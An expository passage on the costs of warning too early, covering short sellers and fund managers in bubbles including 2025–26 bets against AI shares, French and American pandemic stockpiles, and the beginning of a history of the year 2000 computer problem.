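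American brokers generally require a short seller's capital to be at least 30% of the value of the borrowed shares. This fund drops below that once the price has risen about 54%. If it can't find more money, it loses $54. If it finds enough to last until the peak and then gives up, it loses $80. In either case, the fund makes nothing when the price then falls 72%, as the manager predicted.

A smaller bet is safer but pays less. A fund that shorts only $25 of shares is down $20 at the peak, which it can survive, and makes $12.50 in the end.

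Shleifer and Vishny (1997) explain in *The Limits of Arbitrage* how clients can also force a fund out of a trade. In their model, specialist managers invest for clients who don't understand the trades and can judge a manager only by results. When a mispriced asset becomes more mispriced, the manager loses money, even though the expected profit from staying in has risen. The clients can't tell bad luck from bad judgement, so they reasonably trust the manager less and withdraw money.

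In the model, a fund that turns each dollar into x dollars ends up managing ax + 1 − a times its original sum, where a measures how strongly clients react to results. When a is 1, clients neither add nor withdraw money, so a 20% loss leaves 80% of the original sum. When a is 2, the same loss leaves only 60%, because clients withdraw as much as the fund lost. Managers who foresee these withdrawals will bet less.

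### Why informed investors join in

Even a fund with patient clients may not want to bet against a bubble. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) presents a model in which informed investors discover one after another that prices are too high, without knowing how many others have already noticed. The bubble bursts early only if enough of them sell, and no investor can burst it alone. Anyone who sells too soon misses further gains, so each waits for a while. News can cause a crash out of proportion to its importance because it gives investors a common signal to sell.

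Suppose a share rises 5% a month during a bubble and falls 40% when the bubble bursts. Holding it for another month makes money on average as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 11%. At 11% a month, the chance of a crash within a year is 76%. An investor can therefore be fairly sure a crash is coming and still have good reason to own the share.

Many hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy clients and institutions, owned technology stocks during the bubble of the late 1990s. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined the holdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to American regulators between 1998 and 2000. When the Nasdaq, the exchange where most technology companies were listed, peaked in March 2000, the funds had 31% of their share portfolios in highly priced technology stocks, which made up 21% of the whole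 market. The reports leave out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated these from the funds' returns and found that they didn't offset the technology holdings.

The funds don't seem to have been fooled, since they tended to cut their holdings of individual shares before the prices collapsed, and the technology shares they held beat comparable ones by about 4.5% in the following quarter. Other investors took more of the losses. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel found that younger managers of mutual funds, which are open to the general public, bought technology shares as prices rose and held more of them around the peak than older managers did.

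Very few professional investors specialised in betting that prices would fall. In December 1998, only 12 of the 746 hedge funds in one large database were dedicated short sellers. Brunnermeier and Nagel estimate that even these funds didn't start betting specifically against technology stocks until after July 1999.

### How often steep rises end in a crash

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. To test this, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and in 21 of them prices crashed within the next two years, falling at least 40% from some point in that period.

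Steeper rises were more likely to end in a crash:

| Rise over two years | Cases | Share that crashed | Average return over the next two years, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

Of 40 industries whose share prices had doubled, 21 then crashed, while an industry picked at random had a 14% chance of crashing in any two years. A warning after prices had doubled was therefore well justified, but it was a poor basis for short selling. The 21 industries that crashed returned an average of −42% over two years, and the other 19 returned an average of 46%. Someone who shorted all 40 equally would have made almost nothing, even before paying to borrow the shares.

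Even a short seller who could identify the 21 crashes in advance would have had a hard time. Prices in those industries rose another 30% on average before peaking about six months later. Computer hardware shares, which had already doubled by March 1999, rose another 113% over the next 17 months. In the first year, shares lost 41% in the nine cases where the crash began within three months, but gained 22% in the other twelve.

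Greenwood and colleagues conclude that Fama is right about average returns after a steep rise but wrong to claim that nothing can be predicted. Crashes and low returns were more likely when prices had recently accelerated, volatility had increased, and companies were issuing many new shares. The 40 cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because several of the industries belonged to the same bubble. However, about half of 107 similar rises in other countries also ended in a crash.

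Under the two-year limit, a forecaster who warned in 1996 gets no credit for a crash in 2000. The limit also makes the 30% figure understate how badly the earliest forecasters did, because warnings given three or four years ahead count as wrong.

### Five fund managers

Tony Dye was chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, one of Britain's largest managers of pension money. By 1996, when the FTSE 100 index of large British companies was near 4,000, he thought shares were far too expensive and had moved billions of pounds into cash. The cash didn't lose money, as a bet against shares would have, but his clients fell behind investors who still owned shares. Newspapers called him "Dr Doom". In 1999 the firm came 66th out of 67 in a ranking of pension managers, and clients left.

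Dye left early in 2000, a few weeks before technology shares peaked. The FTSE 100 had reached 6,930 at the end of 1999. By March 2003 it had fallen to 3,287, about 18% below its level when Dye first warned about it.

Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, one of the world's largest hedge fund firms, had about $22 billion at its peak in 1998. Robertson refused to invest in the technology boom. In October 1999, with clients leaving, the firm lengthened the notice they had to give before withdrawing money from three months to six. Brunnermeier and Nagel found that one of its main funds still lost about 25% of its assets to withdrawals in the last quarter of that year. Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the firm, which had about $6 billion left, just as technology shares began to fall.

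Tiger's failure can't be attributed only to being early about technology shares, because it had also lost heavily on the Japanese yen in 1998 and on a large stake in US Airways. Omega Advisors, another large manager that held relatively few technology shares, survived.

Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, bet against internet shares early in 1999, lost money and admitted having been "too early". Unlike Robertson, he then bought into the boom. Soros's firm raised the technology share of its stock portfolio from under 20% to about 60% in the third quarter of that year. New money came in, but the firm still held a lot of these shares when they fell. Druckenmiller resigned in April 2000, although Soros's firm stayed in business. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote a Wall Street analyst who said of both Robertson and Druckenmiller that "they carried him out feet first".

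Jeremy Grantham's firm, GMO, began selling American shares in late 1997, when prices passed their 1929 peak of 21 times earnings. Prices then rose to 35 times earnings. By Grantham's account, GMO lost half of its asset allocation business, then more than made up its losses when prices fell. Grantham has estimated that clients usually tolerate about three years of bad results, roughly as long as this bubble lasted after GMO began selling.

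In 2005 Michael Burry, who ran a small hedge fund called Scion Capital, began buying credit default swaps on bonds backed by risky American home loans. A credit default swap is a kind of insurance that pays out if a bond fails, and its buyer can't lose more than the premiums. If insuring $100 of bonds costs $2 a year, being two years early costs $4, whereas the short seller in the earlier example lost $80.

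The premiums and the falling market value of the swaps still hurt Scion's returns. The fund lost about 18% in 2006, a good year for the stock market, and clients demanded their money back. Burry refused to let them withdraw the part invested in the swaps. The swaps paid off in 2007, and Burry made about $100 million personally and over $700 million for the clients.

Burry's clients made that profit because he stopped them from leaving. More generally, hedge funds whose contracts restrict withdrawals have tended to recover faster after a bad year. But the same restrictions would also trap clients in a fund whose manager was wrong, so clients have good reason to resist them.

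### Greenspan's question and Rajan's warning

On the evening of 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. People often cite this as a warning that was right but early. One way to test it is to compare that day's closing prices with later ones:

| Index | 5 December 1996 | Peak in 2000 | Low in October 2002 | Low in March 2009 |
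|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 744 | 1,527 | 777 | 677 |
| Dow Jones | 6,437 | 11,723 | 7,286 | 6,547 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1,300 | 5,049 | 1,114 | 1,269 |

After the technology bubble burst, the Nasdaq was the only major American stock index to fall below its level on the day of Alan Greenspan's 1996 "irrational exuberance" speech. The S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies, was 4% above its own level from that day at its lowest point in 2002. It fell below that level in 2009, but home loans and bank failures caused that crash, so it isn't evidence that shares were too expensive in 1996.

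The comparison is slightly unfair to Greenspan because it ignores what a seller could have earned on the money. American Treasury bills paid about 5% a year in the late 1990s, while dividends on the S&P 500 were under 2%. By October 2002, someone who had moved from shares to bills on the day of the speech was ahead, after being behind for nearly all of the previous five and a half years.

Greenspan suffered little for being early. He had framed his warning as a question and given no date, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by only a quarter of a point the following March, and he kept his job until 2006. Dye, who had come to much the same view in the year of Greenspan's warning, invested other people's money accordingly and lost his position.

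Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke in August 2005 at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, held in Greenspan's honour. He warned that pay in finance rewarded managers for taking hidden risks of rare but severe losses, and that banks might stop lending to one another in a crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided". Two years later banks did stop lending to one another. Rajan became known as one of the few who had seen the crisis coming, and in 2013 he became governor of India's central bank.

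Rajan had several advantages over Dye. The crisis came within two years and unfolded much as he had described. He had no clients to lose and could return to a professorship at the University of Chicago. His standing may never have fallen far, since a hostile reception at one conference is a small setback for a leading economist.

Nobody seems to have counted how often investors who warn too early regain their standing. Of the four fund managers in this section, Burry became famous and Grantham's firm recovered, but Dye never got his old job back and Robertson never reopened his fund to the public. They are well known partly because a crash came, so the typical outcome is probably worse.

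### Bets against AI shares

Burry was also the best-known investor to bet against AI shares in 2025. His firm reported holding put options on the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Palantir on 30 September. These gave it the right to sell the companies' shares at a set price until a certain date. It reported the Palantir options at $912 million, the value of the shares they covered, but Burry said they had cost $9.2 million.

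A put option limits how much an investor can lose by being early, but it expires, so the buyer is predicting that the price will fall by a particular date. Before starting a newsletter, Burry told his clients in a letter dated 27 October 2025 that he would return their money and that his view of what shares were worth had differed from the market's for some time.

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. Hillerberg (2026), in *Nvidia short sellers beat GameStop*, estimates that investors shorting Nvidia made $14.7 billion in the ten trading days to 10 November, a record for any American share. They made $17.4 billion over 21 trading days, as the price fell from $226.32 to $168.89.

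Investors who had been short for a long time had much larger losses to recover. Nvidia closed at $110.57 on 6 March 2025. If short sellers had kept about 300 million shares short, close to the number before the fall, from then until 13 October 2026, they would have lost around $35 billion, twice what they made in their record month. Someone who shorted Nvidia at about $187 on the date of Burry's filing would have been down 21% in October 2026 and up less than 10% on 10 November.

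It also isn't clear that the fall vindicated those who had warned that AI companies were overvalued, because a company scandal helped to cause it. The fall began around the time of press reports about Nvidia's chief executive, which were followed by a board investigation. Part of it came in a wider sell-off of AI shares on 5 November. Hillerberg found no sign that short sellers had anticipated any of this, since the number of shares sold short had dropped slightly just before the first report.

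The date of the bet mattered even more for Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. According to *Michael Burry Says He Tried to Warn You About Nebius* (Phillips, 2026), its shares fell to $81.31 on 20 November 2026, slightly below where they had ended 2025 and 72% below their June record, which was therefore about $290. Shorting Nebius at that peak made 72% by November. An investor who shorted it at the end of 2025 was down more than twice the value of the original sale by June, and would have roughly broken even by November if a broker had let them hold on that long.

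Many other professionals acted late or were caught unprepared. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds increase short bets against Big Tech* reports that hedge funds increased their bets against large technology companies in October. Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November* found that short selling rose in most AI shares after the fall had begun. This fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's idea that investors wait for a shared signal. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?* that the early November sell-off also hit hedge funds hard.

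On 20 November the Nasdaq 100 index was still about 2% higher than on the date of Burry's filing, so a general bet against technology shares had not yet made money. *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Burry owned mostly shares, while he was urging his readers to study a warning about the debts of AI companies. He could keep warning at little cost because he was no longer betting heavily on a fall.

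### The forecasters nobody remembers

People remember Burry for being right in 2007 and seldom mention his later mistakes. On 31 January 2023, when the S&P 500 was at 4,077, he posted one word, "Sell". The index fell about 5% by mid-March, and at the end of that month Burry wrote that he had been wrong. By the end of November 2026 the index was about 80% higher than on the day of the post, the same rise that ruined the fund in the example.

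Grantham's record is mixed too. In January 2021 he called the American market a bubble and guessed that it would last until early summer at the latest. The S&P 500 kept rising for a year, then fell 25%, to a low about 4% below its level when he wrote. It has since doubled, so whether he was slightly early or badly wrong depends on the end date.

Famous cases mislead because reporters wait until a crash has happened to look for people who predicted it. Suppose 200 commentators each pick an industry at random and predict that it will crash within two years. At the 14% base rate from Greenwood and colleagues, about 28 will be right. If all 200 try again, about four will be right both times by chance, and those four will get the interviews and book contracts.

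The same data include cases where a warning would have turned out badly. Computer software shares had doubled by August 1978 and returned another 128% over the next two years. Healthcare shares did much the same after April 1980, returning 124%. Any fund managers who lost clients by refusing to buy these shares have not had films made about them.

The histories of Dye, Robertson, Grantham and Burry show what can happen to people who predict crashes correctly but early, though not how often such predictions are right. Greenwood and colleagues' full list of steep rises suggests that being early is normal, since prices had already peaked in only four of the 21 industries that crashed.

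### How public warnings differ

Most people who give public warnings face milder penalties for being early than fund managers do. A scientist who says every year that a levee is too low may lose listeners, but no broker can force the scientist to stop. Years without a flood also don't add to a financial loss, as rising prices do for a short seller. Public warners are more like Burry as a newsletter writer than as a fund manager, unless they have spent other people's money or persuaded a government to pass a costly rule.

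A short seller also needs the disaster that a public warner usually wants to prevent. If investors heed the warning and sell, the price falls and the short seller profits, so the preparedness paradox is not a problem for short sellers.

The hedge funds could ride the bubble, holding shares they knew were overpriced, partly because they could sell them in a day. Waiting for others to move made sense for many investors in 1999, but it is a bad guide when protection takes longer to build than the danger takes to arrive. A city with a weak levee, for example, needs years to repair it, and the flood may come first.

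## Pandemic preparations from 1976 to Covid-19

Governments that prepare for a pandemic have to spend money years before they know whether they will need what they buy. In a familiar account, officials hear an alarm and stock up, the disease turns out mild, and the public ridicules them. Their successors then let the defences run down just before a severe disease arrives. Stocks can also run down without any public anger, so each step in this account needs its own evidence, even for France from 2005 to 2020, which seems to fit it almost perfectly.

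### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests showed that it had spread to more than 200 of them, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns.

*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes the decision from the inside, as David Sencer was then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that ran the programme. The CDC's vaccine advisers saw a rare opportunity, because manufacturers had never before had time to make much vaccine against a new pandemic strain. They had to hurry because manufacturers, who grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the year's production and were about to slaughter the roosters. The CDC argued that the government "can tolerate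 unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed and announced a $137 million plan to vaccinate the whole population.

Health workers vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, and the virus never reappeared. But some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean roughly 450 extra cases. Federal officials halted the vaccinations on 16 December, and in February the new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

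In 1976, officials were worried about the Fort Dix virus and the coming winter, and their warning was a false alarm. The virus behind the 2009 pandemic also came from pigs, but it was a new mixture of strains that appeared 33 years later, so the 1976 warning does not count as an early one for that pandemic.

A reasonable decision can still lead to a false alarm, and Sencer and Millar continued to defend the decision to vaccinate. They had an obvious interest in doing so, but the alternative was also risky. One adviser had wanted to make the vaccine and store it, which would have avoided the Guillain-Barré cases. At the programme's actual pace, though, vaccinating every American would have taken most of a year, so if the virus had returned that winter, the stored vaccine would have reached many people too late.

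Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard studied the swine flu affair for the new health secretary in 1978. They thought experts had been overconfident on thin evidence, and that officials had decided too much at once. In March 1976 the government only had to decide whether to make the vaccine, but it also committed itself to injecting everyone. Officials also didn't settle in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. The study's closing chapter, *Reflections*, also discusses how agencies can protect their reputations. In a later interview, *Swine flu of 1976*, Fineberg put avoiding overconfidence first, and noted that major flu pandemics happen only about three times a century.

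Sencer lost his job, but the effect on public trust is less clear. According to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the episode set off an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". That backlash is hard to see in how Americans responded to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012) surveyed people during that pandemic. By that winter, 41% of American adults said they had taken the new swine flu vaccine, compared with 12% in France and 11% in Germany. American uptake was by far the highest of the five countries, though it might have been higher still without the events of 1976.

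### Bird flu stockpiles and the 2009 pandemic

In 2005 the H5N1 bird flu virus was spreading quickly among animals. It killed a large share of the few people who caught it, and doctors suspected that it had passed between people. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked all its member states to prepare for a pandemic.

France bought masks because it had no vaccine or suitable drug against the virus. According to the report of a French Senate inquiry, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), the state planned to hold a billion surgical masks, which mainly stop sick people from infecting others, and a billion tightly fitting FFP2 masks (similar to American N95s), which protect the wearer. Planners assumed that 25 to 30% of the population would fall ill and that each patient would need a box of 50 surgical masks. By January 2009 the whole pandemic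 stock was worth €592 million, according to *Rapport d’information fait au nom de la commission des affaires sociales* (Milon, 2011).

The 2009 pandemic was a different flu, H1N1, which had passed from pigs to people. Doctors first noticed it in Mexico. French planners had prepared for an H5N1 pandemic that would kill between 91,000 and 210,000 people in France. The official French death toll from H1N1 was 342. Worldwide, laboratories had confirmed about 18,000 deaths by April 2010, though researchers later estimated the true toll at around 280,000.

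A new virus did spread around the world within months, so this was not a false alarm. In the terms used to grade tornado warnings, people were over-warned, because the forecast was right about the kind of event but greatly overstated its intensity.

Critics still treated the 2009 H1N1 pandemic as a false alarm. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, Flynn (2010) accused the WHO of greatly overrating the danger and wasting public money. Some governments had "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers that took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic. Flynn noted that the WHO had removed severity from its description of the alert phases a month before the declaration, and that it refused to name the members of its emergency committee. A *British Medical Journal* investigation published the same month as Flynn's report found that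 some scientists who had advised the WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to benefit.

The WHO appointed a review committee chaired by Fineberg, who had helped write the study of the 1976 swine flu program. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing and no sign that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. But it faulted the WHO for lacking a good measure of severity and for keeping the emergency committee's membership secret. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, while most of the critics had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the episode.

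Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, found that government messages about the H1N1 vaccine still diverged from what the public believed, even though officials had paid careful attention to Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons from 1976. The planning and stockpiling that began in 2004 may have helped more. Tevi Troy credits them in *Swine Flu Hotwash*, though he had been a senior health official under George W. Bush and was judging his own administration's work.

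### France's unused vaccines

Roselyne Bachelot, the French health minister, ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine in 2009, enough to give two doses to about three quarters of the population. By autumn, one dose per person looked very likely to be enough, and the European regulator confirmed this on 20 November. Only about a million people had come forward for vaccination by the end of that month. The government waited until January to cancel 50 million doses and paid the manufacturers €48.5 million in compensation.

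France vaccinated 5.4 million people, or 8.5% of the population, and gave about 12 million doses to the WHO. By December 2010 it had destroyed more than 10 million expired doses, and nearly 10 million more were due to expire within a year. The campaign cost between €700 million and €760 million, or roughly €130 to €140 for each person vaccinated.

France's national auditors criticised the government for signing contracts that did not let it reduce its order. The manufacturer Baxter had agreed with some other countries to reserve part of its capacity, deliver a minimum quantity, and supply more if the pandemic proved severe. Milon doubts that France could have got much better terms, because manufacturers imposed almost the same conditions on every government except Spain's. France's earlier contracts, signed in 2005 with less urgency, were hardly more favourable.

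Most French adults had rejected the official advice to be vaccinated against pandemic H1N1 flu before anyone could know how the winter of 2009 would end, so the pandemic's mildness doesn't fully explain their loss of faith in vaccines. *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population* (Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 2,253 adults conducted between 17 and 25 November 2009, during the epidemic. Only 17% had taken the vaccine or intended to. The government also made vaccination inconvenient by sending people to special centres and not letting family doctors give the vaccine until 12 January 2010, when the epidemic was over.

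Distrust then spread to other vaccines. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination during the 2009 influenza A(H1N1)* (Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues, 2013) compared three large telephone surveys. The share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general was 8.5% in 2000, 9.6% in 2005 and 38.2% in 2010. Half of the 2010 group specifically mentioned the H1N1 vaccine. Even if they objected to no other vaccine, the remaining 19% of adults would be about twice the 2005 share.

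French support for vaccination had partly recovered by 2016, when about three quarters of adults favoured it, compared with about nine in ten before the pandemic. Seasonal flu vaccination was less affected. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* describes a modest rise in coverage during the pandemic, a clear drop the next winter in most high-risk groups, and little change for several years afterwards.

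Flynn had feared that lost confidence would be disastrous in the next, worse pandemic. In France it was at least a serious obstacle, and the first Covid-19 vaccinations went slowly. The government had to use a good deal of compulsion to overcome the distrust, requiring a health pass to enter cafés and long-distance trains. By early 2022, more than nine in ten adults had taken a Covid-19 vaccine.

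### How France lost its masks

The French state held about 1.7 billion masks in 2009. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), the record of a parliamentary hearing, Bachelot said she had added 500 million and left her successors 2.2 billion. By the Sénat's count, the reserve was down to 117 million in March 2020.

FFP2 masks filter less well as they age, so they carried a three-year expiry date, later extended to five years. The last large order dates from July 2009. In January 2012 the director general of health proposed buying no more until 2014. There were sensible grounds for a pause. The state still had about 500 million, health workers had used only 48 million of the 180 million it distributed during the 2009 pandemic, and a panel of experts had recommended giving FFP2 masks only to the people most exposed.

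The same experts had recommended keeping a state reserve. But in 2013 a government policy document left employers to decide whether to stock masks for their own staff, and health officials took this to mean that the state no longer had to stock them. The orders never resumed. Nobody checked whether hospitals and family doctors had bought their own masks, and many hadn't. The Sénat's *Santé publique* (2020), a summary of the same inquiry, reports that the stock of FFP2 masks fell by 99.9%, from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. The government's answer to a parliamentary question by Ciotti, in *Nombre de masques dits FFP2*, gives a lower peak of 484 million at the end of 2012, but also shows that the stock then ran out.

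The surgical masks had no expiry date. In 2014 a new standard limited how many bacteria they could carry, and officials took four years to have the old ones tested. In 2018 the samples failed, and the government wrote off 613 million masks. The director general of health ordered 50 million replacements, and another 50 million if the budget allowed. Agnès Buzyn, the health minister, told the Senate inquiry that nobody had informed her of the shortage until January 2020.

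The Senate inquiry also found emails showing that the public health agency had altered an expert report at the director general's request. The experts appeared to recommend a state "stock" of a billion surgical masks, but the published version used the word "need" instead.

About 360 million of the rejected masks were still in storage when Covid-19 arrived, because incineration had fallen behind. According to Marisol Touraine, a former health minister, tests in April 2020 showed that they still filtered almost as well as when new. France had apparently destroyed some 250 million masks that would have protected people far better than no mask at all.

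By mid-June 2020 the government had ordered 3.9 billion masks for €2.8 billion. The Senate inquiry estimated that rebuilding a reserve of a billion surgical masks in 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis.

In a rough cost-loss calculation at these prices, a reserve replaced every five years would have cost between €5 million and €6 million a year, plus storage. That is worth paying to avoid a €450 million emergency purchase if the chance of needing the masks is a little over 1% a year. Fineberg's figure of three flu pandemics a century implies about a 3% chance of a pandemic each year. Not every pandemic calls for a billion masks, as 2009 showed, but the calculation also leaves out the main reason for having masks, which is to prevent infections.

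### Backlash or budget cuts

Several people involved blame the decline in preparation on the reaction to the 2009 pandemic response. Didier Houssin, who was director general of health during that pandemic, told senators that the government had more or less abandoned preparation for political and financial reasons. Critics had said that it did too much between 2005 and 2009, so it stopped investing. Bachelot told the Assembly that the attacks on her had been so violent that she could understand the fears of her successors, who may have concluded that doing too much was riskier than doing too little. Police had questioned senior members of her staff, though this led to no further action.

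Other witnesses blamed money. Xavier Bertrand, the minister who began building the mask stock, attributed the loss of the FFP2 masks to short-term budgeting. The former head of the public health agency told the Assemblée nationale that the agency had lost 20% of its staff. The Senate inquiry could find no real basis for the 2018 decision not to replace the surgical masks, except the budget.

All these witnesses had reputations to protect, so the order of events is better evidence than their accounts. By one official's figures, the surgical mask stock fell only from 796 million in 2009 to 714 million at the end of 2017. If anger about 2009 had destroyed the reserve, the stocks of both surgical and FFP2 masks should have disappeared soon afterwards. The FFP2 stock shrank because officials failed to restart purchases after a pause, an easy mistake to make even without public ridicule.

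The 2009 vaccination campaign was much more popular in the United States than in France. Even so, the United States never replaced most of the roughly 85 million N95 respirators it distributed from its national stockpile during that pandemic. Congress capped spending in 2011, and the stockpile's managers gave priority to drugs against threats such as anthrax and smallpox. In March 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million N95s left.

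In 2006, when bird flu was in the news, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger of California had the state buy three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each, along with about 50 million respirators and 2,400 ventilators. The equipment cost more than $200 million. Five years later, the state faced a deficit of about $26 billion, and Governor Jerry Brown ended the funding for its upkeep, saving less than $6 million a year.

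Both American stocks ran down without a French-style scandal, so ordinary budget cutting and inattention seem to explain most of the decline. The backlash probably made the decline worse in France by discouraging anyone from defending the spending, but the evidence for that is mostly the opinion of people who had spent the money.

Bachelot also described an organisational cause that doesn't depend on public anger. In 2007 France set up a separate agency, Éprus, to manage its emergency stocks, but in 2016 the government merged it into the larger public health agency. Bachelot argued that an organisation responsible for both daily business and long-term preparation always puts the daily business first.

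Her reputation recovered once events had made her look prudent. She returned to government as culture minister on 6 July 2020, five days after the hearing. Sencer's reputation did not recover in the same way, because the pandemic feared in 1976 never came.

### Which preparations lasted

When a government buys supplies for a danger with no known date, they have to stay usable until it arrives. The H1N1 vaccine was nearly useless after two years because it expired and worked against only one virus. FFP2 masks lasted up to five years. Ventilators and mobile hospitals can last longer, but only if somebody keeps paying for storage and repairs. If the state hasn't budgeted for that upkeep, the equipment will help only if the danger comes soon.

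Mask factories also need regular orders. In 2005 France signed contracts with four domestic mask makers because it expected China to keep its own masks in a crisis. One of them, with a factory at Plaintel in Brittany, committed to reaching 180 million FFP2 masks a year. In the January 2012 note, the director general warned that a break in orders could endanger these firms. The state stopped ordering anyway, and the Plaintel factory closed in 2018.

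The experts who advised the government in 2011 recommended a cheap way to stop the masks from expiring unused. The state would rotate its stock by giving masks that were close to expiry to hospitals, which use masks every day, and buying only enough new ones to replace them. This would have spread the cost evenly, kept some orders flowing to manufacturers, and prevented most of the reserve from failing a test in the same month. The agency was still considering the idea when Covid-19 arrived.

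Of the preparations made before Covid-19, scientific knowledge lasted best. Some researchers kept working on vaccines against SARS and MERS, coronavirus diseases that appeared in 2002 and 2012, although neither became a pandemic. By 2017 a group working on MERS had found how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which makes the protein a better target for the immune system. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech made the same change to the spike protein in their Covid-19 vaccines. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome.

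That research was useful partly because it applied to a whole family of viruses. Preparation for one particular virus was less useful. France's 2005 contracts for a future pandemic vaccine gave it little security in 2009, because the two suppliers lacked capacity and one had no approved design. Research can also stall during a quiet period. A team in Texas developed a SARS vaccine but couldn't find money to test it in people after interest in the disease faded.

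Successful research is easy to pick out in hindsight, and nobody has counted how many other projects from those years produced nothing useful. The comparison with masks is still fair in one respect, because a published result costs almost nothing to keep.

### Bird flu and funding in 2026

The human bird flu pandemic that people warned of in 2005 hasn't happened, but it still could. H5N1 has infected nearly 1,000 people since 2003 and killed about half of them, and in 2024 it began spreading among American dairy cattle. If the chance of a pandemic was 10% a year, the probability of going 21 years without one was only 11%, but if the chance was 2% a year, the probability was 65%. The absence of a pandemic is therefore good evidence against the most alarming forecasts of 2005 and weak evidence against the moderate ones. The virus has also changed since then, so a low risk in the past doesn't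 guarantee a low risk now.

Meanwhile the United States has cut the kind of preparation that worked best in 2020. In 2025 it cancelled contracts worth more than $700 million under which Moderna was developing mRNA vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic strains. It then began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. In January 2026 it left the WHO. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, justified the mRNA cuts by saying that such vaccines protect poorly against infections like Covid-19 and flu, not by arguing that the bird flu warnings had been false alarms.

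## The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 computer problem, also called Y2K or the millennium bug, had a known date, unlike the next pandemic, so people who warned of it couldn't get the date wrong. Most computers kept working on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether years of repairs had prevented a disaster or there had never been much to prevent.

### How two missing digits spoil a calculation

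Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year. To work out someone's age, they subtracted the year of birth from the current year. Glass gives the example of a person born in 1932. In 1999 the program correctly calculates the person's age as 99 − 32 = 67, but in 2000 it calculates 00 − 32 = −32. Some programs would stop at a negative age, while others would use it in later calculations.

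Comparing dates causes trouble too. In *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a discussion from January 1985, a programmer describes a backup file made on 1 October 1999 that a company wants to keep for four months. The computer stores the expiry date as 02/01/00, treats that date as long past, and deletes the file the next morning.

Leaving out the century made sense at first because storage was expensive. *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (Invention & Technology, 1999) reports that leasing a megabyte of disk space cost about $900 a month in 1963, $130 in the early 1970s and roughly $2 in the early 1980s, all in 1999 dollars. A company with a million customer records and one date in each would have saved two megabytes, worth $1,800 a month in 1963 but only about $4 by the early 1980s. Yet according to The New York Review of Books, programmers were still putting two-digit years into new programs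 well into the 1990s, out of habit.

### Warnings from 1960 to 1999

Bob Bemer helped create COBOL, the main programming language for business. In the late 1950s, Mormon genealogists needed dates from earlier centuries, so he devised a feature that allowed four-digit years, according to Time's *The History And The Hype*. Bemer later said there would have been no problem if programmers had written "PIC 9999" instead of "PIC 99" for the year.

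Bemer and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for four-digit years in 1960. According to a timeline in *Time*, the US National Bureau of Standards kept the two-digit year in 1967 under pressure from the Pentagon. Bemer published a warning in a Honeywell company journal in 1971 and another in *Interface Age*, a magazine with many more readers, in 1979. Hardly anyone acted on either, and he retired in 1982.

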